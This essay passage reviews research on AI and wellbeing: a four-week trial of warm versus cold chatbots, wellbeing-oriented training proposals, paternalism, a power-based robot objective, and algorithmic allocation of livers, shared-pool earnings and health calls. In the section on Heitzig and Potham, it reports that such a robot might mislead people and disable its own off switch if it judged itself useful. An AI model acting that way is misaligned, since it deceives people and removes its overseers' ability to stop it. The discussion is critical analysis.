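Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested how people's responses to a chatbot change over time. They recruited 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census, to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89 per cent finished. The researchers adjusted the internal activations of a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm, with jokes, personal stories and signs of interest in the user. They randomly assigned participants to a version, to emotional or political topics, and to a chatbot with or without a memory of earlier chats.

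On scales from 0 to 100, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth. Ratings of the warm versions fell slowly while ratings of the cold ones rose. If both trends continued, the gap would close after about a dozen more sessions. People didn't find the warm versions any more helpful.

The researchers also measured attachment by asking people each week how sad they felt when conversations ended. Users of the warm versions reported 6 points more sadness on average, and the difference grew over the month. At the end of the trial, they were also 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. People's sense that the chatbot understood them declined over the trial, and it fell faster among users of the warm versions.

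Kirk and colleagues compared each participant's trend in liking the chatbot with their trend in sadness at parting. About 23 per cent came to like the chatbot less while feeling sadder at parting, which the researchers treat as a sign of growing dependence. They estimate one extra case for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional. This pattern isn't a diagnosis of addiction. Some of the rise in sadness may also have been a response to the end of the trial, since most of it came in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose the chatbot.

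The researchers also measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing before and after. The warm versions slightly improved people's mood just after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. By the end, the effects of the warm and cold versions on emotional health differed by no more than about 0.05 standard deviations, and there was no clear difference in social health. People who had discussed emotional topics had worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

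To see whether the emotional conversations had caused harm, the researchers compared these participants with 1,506 others who talked to the chatbot only once and answered questions a month later. Emotional health was about the same after a month of emotional conversations as after a single chat, but better after a month of political ones. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that people who had emotional conversations missed a benefit rather than suffered direct harm. The comparison is weaker than the main trial because people weren't assigned at random between the two studies. The size of the political benefit is also doubtful, because the estimate of 0.09 isn't at the centre of its reported interval of 0.08 to 0.25, as it should be.

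Short-run liking was therefore a poor guide to later wellbeing. A developer who compared the versions in one session would have chosen a warm one, but its users would have been no better off four weeks later. The warm versions also changed their users' views, making them more likely to see the chatbot as a friend and to believe that AI systems can be conscious. These effects tended to be strongest for moderately warm versions, and the researchers estimate that typical models released in 2025 were already close to that level of warmth.

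The trial compared kinds of chatbot, so it doesn't show how people would have fared without one. Its results come from short daily chats in the general population and may not apply to heavy use or to people in crisis. Anderson and colleagues cite a study with similar results, in which Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found that people readily followed personal advice from AI but their wellbeing didn't improve.

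### Training on what happens later

Anderson and colleagues want developers to offer at least one optional mode trained for users' long-term wellbeing. They give the example of someone who keeps asking whether a person she likes romantically has lost interest in her. "They're probably just busy" may be a fine answer once. Repeated for weeks, it can delay an honest look at the relationship, although no single reply would get a bad rating.

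Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal, from cheapest to most expensive. Developers could score each reply for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as encouraging the user to see another person's point of view. They could train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. Or they could follow up with users and favour whole conversations that led to less regret or greater clarity. Developers would still need to check the first signal against people's lives, and the third requires data that users might prefer to keep private. Anderson and colleagues reply that follow-ups should be voluntary and minimal, and that using measures such as engagement also affects people's lives without anyone checking how.

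Reducing regret is a risky goal if the system can change the person who reports it. After a month of reading tips, Dana wouldn't regret them; she would rate those days 9 and wonder why she had ever read anything else. A safer test would reward the app only when she approves of the results later and they fit the goals she stated at the start. That would count against the tips, but it would also count against the piano if she had never wanted to learn.

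An optional mode may reach few of the people it could help. Most people leave their settings alone, as Stray noted about social media feeds, and Kirk and colleagues' participants initially preferred the warmer versions. But the cold versions became more popular with use, so a less ingratiating assistant might keep users who gave it time.

Laukkonen and colleagues, some of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, propose a broader aim called *positive alignment*. They compare most work on AI safety to a psychology that studied only mental illness. A system that avoids every known harm may still do little to help people live well. They therefore want developers to build systems that remain safe and actively support human and ecological flourishing, with people and communities deciding for themselves what flourishing means.

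### When help becomes paternalism

*Paternalism* means interfering with someone's choices for her own good. The paternalism objection to both proposals is that a developer would have to decide what is good for millions of people and then push them towards it. A coach that keeps questioning Dana's choices could become coercive, even if its designers meant well.

Anderson and colleagues argue that users should stay in control. Users would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them. When the assistant disagreed, it would briefly explain why, citing the user's own goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it or change the mode. Laukkonen and colleagues similarly distinguish guidance that people have authorised from goals set by someone else. One person may reasonably ask a system to hold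 her to her long-term aims, while another may want a system that simply follows instructions.

These replies are convincing when a person's wishes are stable. They are less convincing when those wishes change, because the earlier self gives consent but the later self is interfered with. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant refuses, it imposes her earlier wishes on her present self, but if it obeys, her original request achieved nothing.

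The user's right to overrule the assistant, which Anderson and colleagues describe, favours the present self. A designer could soften this by letting Alice arrange in advance for any change to take effect the next morning. That would protect her from a passing craving without binding her to a goal she had really abandoned. Commitments that can't be undone are harder to justify. Pettigrew's Fernando, for example, can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity, knowing that once he retires he will want the money to go to his children.

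Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults, labels and interface design can still steer people who are free to choose, and they think outsiders should audit these features. But a developer can't avoid steering people by refusing to think about wellbeing. An app that maximised clicks would also change Dana, even though it wasn't designed to benefit her.

### Power instead of preferences

Another approach is to give people more power to pursue whatever goals they turn out to have. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, design an objective for a robot that never tries to learn anyone's actual goals, partly because people's preferences change. For each possible goal, the robot estimates the probability p that the person would achieve it if she tried, given her habits, her mistakes and what others are likely to do. In the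 version they tested, her power is

log₂(p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 unit of power. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, each with its own two possible outcomes, has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 units. Squaring the probabilities rewards the robot for making people's choices reliable.

To combine people's power, the robot takes the sum inside each person's logarithm, which equals the person's number of options when all of them are certain. It adds up the reciprocals of these sums and tries to keep the total low. If Ann has eight options and Ben has two, the total is 1/8 + 1/2 = 0.625. If both have four, it is 0.5, so the robot prefers the equal split. The robot raises each total to the power 1.1 before adding them up over time, which makes it slightly prefer steady power to alternating gains and losses.

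Heitzig and Potham chose the formula partly to protect a person's last choice. If Ann and Ben have two options each, the total is 1. Leaving Ann with one option would raise it above 1, however many options Ben gained. But this protection is guaranteed only against gains to one other person. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara have two options each, for a total of 1.5. Leaving Ann with one option and giving Ben and Cara five each lowers the total to 1.4, so the robot would do it. Raising the sums to a higher power before taking reciprocals would only increase the number of people needed to outweigh Ann, as with Jones and the football match.

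In a small simulated world, a robot with this objective learned in all five training runs to fetch a key, unlock a door and step out of a person's way. Nobody had told it that the person wanted to reach a square beyond the door. The demonstration is simple, and Heitzig and Potham call for tests with real people and independent attempts to make the approach fail.

The objective avoids some of the difficulty about Dana because the robot needn't decide whether reading is better than betting. The robot would have a reason to keep her away from tips if gambling used up her savings or became a habit that stopped her doing other things. If she only read the tips and never bet, the formula might give it little reason to intervene. The result also depends on which goals the designer lists. If the list separated hundreds of kinds of bet but only a few kinds of book, gambling would seem to increase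 her freedom.

This approach can also be criticised as paternalistic. In Heitzig and Potham's own analysis, a robot whose objective includes a person's future power would give her the means to harm herself only if it judged her rational enough and unlikely to use them. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them coordinate, and might disable its own off switch if it estimated that it was useful enough. Heitzig and Potham consider some of these effects possibly undesirable, and suggest penalising the robot for misleading people about how others will behave.

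More power doesn't guarantee more wellbeing. In Bursztyn and colleagues' experiment, the average student who used TikTok would have paid to have it switched off for everyone on campus. A robot that counted each student's options separately might treat the switch-off as a loss, because every student would have one fewer app. To account for the benefit, it would also have to count a campus without TikTok as a goal, which no student could achieve alone.

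## What has happened when algorithms shared out scarce resources?

Most of the allocators described so far gave out imaginary goods, but the ones in this section affected real people. In the United Kingdom, a formula has ranked patients for many donated livers since 2018. A charity in India uses predictions to decide which mothers its health workers call. Researchers at Google DeepMind have also tested learned allocators on thousands of people playing for money. These cases differ in whose wellbeing the system counted, over what period, and who lost out.

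### How the liver score works

Before 2018, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients according to need. Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe the scheme that replaced this system in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. For most patients, the scheme relies on a Transplant Benefit Score that combines two statistical models. One predicts how long a patient would survive on the waiting list, and the other how long they would survive after a transplant. The score uses 21 facts about the patient, including age, and seven about the donor, according to *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, a presentation by NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme.

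Each model produces a curve showing the patient's chance of still being alive at each point over the next five years. The area under the curve is the number of those years that the patient can expect to live. The benefit is the area with a transplant minus the area without one. Suppose Ann and Ben are both waiting, and the models make these predictions:

| | Ann, aged 30 | Ben, aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
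| Years alive out of the next five, without a transplant | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Years alive out of the next five, with a transplant | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Benefit over five years | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Benefit over a whole life | 30 | 12 |

Ben gets the liver, although Ann would gain many more years from it. The score gives full weight to the first five years and none to later ones, like a discount factor of 1 for five years and 0 after that.

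Ben comes first because the five-year limit removes most of Ann's advantage and because the model predicts that he would die sooner than she would while waiting. The limit alone wouldn't put him first. If he could also expect to live 3.0 of the next five years without a transplant, his benefit would be 1.2 and the liver would go to Ann.

PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, says that the scheme measured benefit over five years because longer-term data were lacking when it began, and that this underestimates the benefit to younger people. The statement quotes a 2024 modelling study by Attia and colleagues, which found that the predicted benefit of a transplant rises with age. Some older patients who weren't ill enough to qualify for the waiting list had a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with severe disease.

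Correcting the score to count whole lives would be complicated. The figure of 30 years for Ann applies only if her alternative is no transplant. If she could safely wait for another liver, giving this one to Ben might save them both. A better score would compare a transplant now with a transplant later, which requires predicting how many livers will become available and who else will need them.

### Fewer deaths and longer waits

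NHS Blood and Transplant defends the scheme on its *National Liver Offering Scheme* page, saying it expected the scheme to increase the years of life gained from donated livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list. After the change, more livers went to older patients and fewer to younger ones, short-term deaths on the list fell, and death rates became more equal across age groups. On this evidence, younger patients lost a survival advantage they had under the old arrangements.

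Later figures are less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* compares patients who joined the list before and after the change. Within a year of joining, 10 to 11 per cent of the earlier patients had died or become too ill for a transplant, compared with 6 to 12 per cent of the later patients, depending on the year. Survival one year after a transplant did not change significantly. Because the two groups joined at different times, and the pandemic disrupted transplants for part of the period, these comparisons can't isolate the effect of the score.

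Younger patients also waited 156 days longer on average than patients over 60, according to a BBC report cited in TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm*. But agediscrimination.info's *Algorithmic bias age discrimination contributing to liver transplant waiting times* points out that younger patients already waited longer before the algorithm was introduced, so the score cannot explain the whole gap.

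The score measures only survival, so it leaves out how bad a long wait can be for someone who survives it. One patient in the charities' statement waited more than three years for a transplant at 39, and by the second year could do little except nap on the sofa. Another had an itch so severe that sleep was almost impossible. Because campaigners chose these accounts, we can't tell from them how common such experiences are.

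The scheme makes some allowance for this by giving a separate route to patients with "variant syndromes", conditions whose burden the main score doesn't capture well. Each eligible liver has about a one in ten chance of going to that route first. During the first 90 months, 491 of 4,910 livers did so, while variant syndromes accounted for about 8 per cent of adults joining the list for non-emergency transplants. Reserving a share of livers means nobody has to decide how many years of life are worth as much as relief from an unbearable itch. It doesn't help patients on the main route whose lives are miserable but who are unlikely to die soon.

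### The review of the liver scheme

NHS Blood and Transplant has already changed the score. It updated the statistical estimates in October 2022, and in May 2023 it stopped considering whether patients without cancer were already in hospital. The charities also mention an adjustment to correct an unintended effect on liver cancer patients.

Critics wanted larger changes. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) argued in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* that patients and clinicians should be able to understand how an algorithm reaches its decisions. A formal review followed. The charity PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors often diagnose in early adulthood. Its September 2025 response to the draft recommendations, *NLOS*, welcomed proposals to stop using age as an unadjusted factor, base the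 score on need and let patients appeal. It also supported a public tool for calculating scores.

A score based on need would not necessarily favour younger patients. If need meant only the risk of dying without a transplant, Ben would still come before Ann, because he can expect to live 2.0 of the next five years and she 3.0. The result would depend on whether the new score also counted quality of life, as the draft proposed, and on how it adjusted for age. PSC Support accepts that doctors lack validated ways to measure quality of life for this purpose. Giving priority to need could also direct livers to people too ill to gain much from them.

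The review was complete by the end of 2025. Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that Ian Rowe, whose name is also on the 2023 critique, and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. NHS Blood and Transplant was still studying how the recommendations would work in practice, so at the start of 2026 it was preparing to redesign the scheme but had not yet replaced it. PSC Support complained that some previously agreed adjustments had not been implemented after more than five years.

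### A pool that players can refill

People waiting for a liver can do little to increase the supply. With other resources, such as a fishery or a loan fund, how much people take or give back determines how much is left to share. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues trained an AI system to manage a resource of this kind in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024, published in Nature Communications in 2025).

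Four players share a pool that starts with 200 units. In each round, the allocator gives each player some units or none. Players keep what they like as earnings and return the rest, which grows by 40 per cent before it goes back into the pool. The pool never holds more than 200 units, and if it runs out, the game ends early. The allocator's objective was the players' total earnings over 40 rounds, with every player and round weighted equally.

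Suppose the allocator gives each player 50 units and each returns 35.7. The pool refills, each player earns 14.3 units per round, and the group earns nearly 2,300 over the whole game. If one player keeps her 50 instead, she earns an extra 35.7 units in that round. But the pool falls to 150, so an equal division gives everyone only 37.5 in the next round. The other three each receive 12.5 fewer units because of her choice, an externality like the delay on the second road.

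Koster and colleagues compared the learned allocator with three simple rules, using 40 groups of four people for each. One rule always divided the pool equally. A proportional rule divided it according to each player's share of the units returned in the previous round. The third was an even mixture of these two. The table shows inequality as the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and close to 1 when one person earns nearly everything.

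| Rule | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Inequality of earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | just under 0.4 |
| Learned | 65% | just over 0.2 |

Equal division usually failed because players could keep their units and still receive the same share as everyone else. Earnings were fairly equal, but only because everyone earned little. Under the proportional rule, a player who returned nothing received nothing in the next round, and so had nothing to return. No game under this rule ended with all four players still taking part.

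The researchers recorded several hundred games, built neural networks that imitated the players, and trained the allocator on these simulated players. It learned to exclude players who returned nothing, typically for one to five rounds, and then readmit them with a more generous offer. It divided the pool more equally when there was plenty to share, and gave more to reliable contributors when there was little. Players earned about 150 per cent more in total than under the proportional rule.

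Most of this behaviour can be reproduced with a formula. If w is the weight on equal division, each player's offer is

w × equal share + (1 − w) × proportional share

and the most successful version used

w = (pool ÷ 200)²²

When the pool is full, w is 1 and everyone gets an equal share. When the pool holds 190 units, w is about 0.32, and someone who returned nothing last time still gets about 15 units. At 150 units, the same person gets less than a tenth of a unit. Players could return only whole units, so a share this small kept them out of the game. Under this formula, people can therefore rejoin only once the pool is large enough to give them a useful share.

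In a second experiment, this formula produced about the same total earnings as the learned allocator, with less inequality. The researchers then trained a new allocator on more data. Players earned more in total under it than under the formula, but their earnings were also less equal. The allocator's objective did not include equality, so training did not reward keeping players' shares close together when that would lower total earnings.

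The players nevertheless preferred the formula. They rated it as fairer and easier to understand, and more of them wanted to play with it again. Some of this preference may reflect how well the researchers could explain the formula. The allocator also gave late rounds more weight than the players had reason to. It counted all 40 rounds equally, but players' bonuses depended on their earnings up to a randomly chosen round, so a late round was less likely to count towards their pay.

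### Letting players vote on the rule

The same group had earlier let players' votes set the objective. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), players invested money together and then received the proceeds under two rules, one designed by an AI system and one by humans. They voted for the rule they preferred, and the researchers trained the system to win a majority. It learned to compensate players who started with less money and to penalise those who contributed too little. Its rule was more popular than rules designed by human players and than several standard alternatives.

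As with the Pell Grant, a majority can outvote a minority that has more at stake. Suppose one rule pays four players 6, 6, 6 and 0, and another pays each of them 5. If everyone votes for their own highest payment, the first rule wins by three votes to one. But the second rule has a higher total (20 instead of 18) and is also better by maximin and Nash welfare. Training a system only to win votes would not favour the second rule.

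The players in the experiment supported a rule that helped people who began with less. But whether a vote protects disadvantaged people depends on how many of them there are and whether others are willing to vote against their own interests. If one player is poor and three are rich, a rule that helps the poor player may lose votes. A majority vote also can't establish how large a loss the minority should have to accept. To limit that loss, a designer would need a welfare floor or some other restriction on the rules that can go to a vote.

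The players in the shared-pool game preferred the formula, but it produced lower total earnings. Choosing a method by earnings alone would ignore what they said about fairness.

### Calls to mothers in India

ARMMAN, an Indian charity, runs a free telephone service called mMitra for women during pregnancy and after birth. *Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) describes a programme of 141 recorded messages over 21 months. Many women stop listening before the end. A live call from a health worker can encourage them to continue, but there are far more women than the workers can call.

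The charity's allocation system is based on a *restless multi-armed bandit*, a mathematical model named after slot machines. Each woman is like a machine a gambler could choose to play. The model is "restless" because women may start or stop listening whether or not anyone calls them. The system predicts how each woman's listening would change with and without a call, then directs calls to those predicted to gain most. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) reports a seven-week study of 23,003 women. Staff called an average of 225 women a week from the system's list, or at most about 1,575 women in total.

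A simplified example with invented figures shows how this choice affects different people:

| | Chance of listening without a call | Chance of listening with a call | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 80% | 85% | 5 points |
| Bina | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| Chitra | 10% | 20% | 10 points |

With one call available, the system chooses Bina. Asha loses little because she will probably listen anyway. Chitra is worst off but doesn't get the call, perhaps because she shares a phone or works long hours, which one call can't change. A rule that gave priority to the worst off would call Chitra instead and lower expected listening by 20 percentage points.

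If poverty makes women harder to help by telephone, a system that maximises total listening may direct fewer calls to poor women. The charity would not see this in the average improvement, so it would need to compare calls and results by income and education. It could also reserve some calls for women with a low predicted gain, as the liver scheme reserves livers for variant syndromes. But if Chitra can't get to a phone, a visit might help her more than a guaranteed call.

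Listening is also only a proxy for health. *Beyond Listenership* (2025) tests whether the calls changed what women did to protect their health, in a registered study that the researchers designed with the charity. *Decisions and Deployment* (2026), an account of the project's first five years, reports sustained improvements in listening and statistically significant improvements in important health behaviours. These results are better evidence about wellbeing than listening figures alone, although healthier behaviour does not necessarily mean better health for every group.

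### From games to institutions

Koster and colleagues suggest that learned allocators should inform policymakers instead of replacing them. Their results support this role because the imitation players predicted how real people would respond to new rules, including the formula, which was absent from their training. A public body could use similar imitation players to test whether a proposed rule might drive people out of a scheme before trying it on anyone. It would still need to check whether people behave the same way when their income or health is at stake.

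Temporary exclusion carries over less well. In the game, anyone who receives a reasonable offer can choose to return some of it, and a player who is shut out for five rounds loses part of a small bonus. A borrower who misses a payment may have lost her job, and a liver patient has done nothing that an allocator could sensibly punish. A patient who misses a few rounds on a transplant list can also die before a more generous offer comes.

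The problem with the proportional rule applies more widely. Koster and colleagues compare it to cutting unemployment benefits in a way that damages people's health and makes it harder for them to work. A system that rewards past performance can take away what people need to perform better, and its records will then make them look like a poor investment.

The case for applying a result elsewhere is strongest for simple rules like the formula for the pool. British patient groups also want a transplant score that people can calculate and challenge. Some complicated systems won't have an equally good simple version, but an institution can measure the difference before deciding whether it justifies a rule that patients can't check.

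Institutions also take longer to correct mistakes. Koster and colleagues could retrain their allocator between experiments and give it new players, but a patient who joined the British waiting list at 27 can't get back the years spent waiting for a better score.
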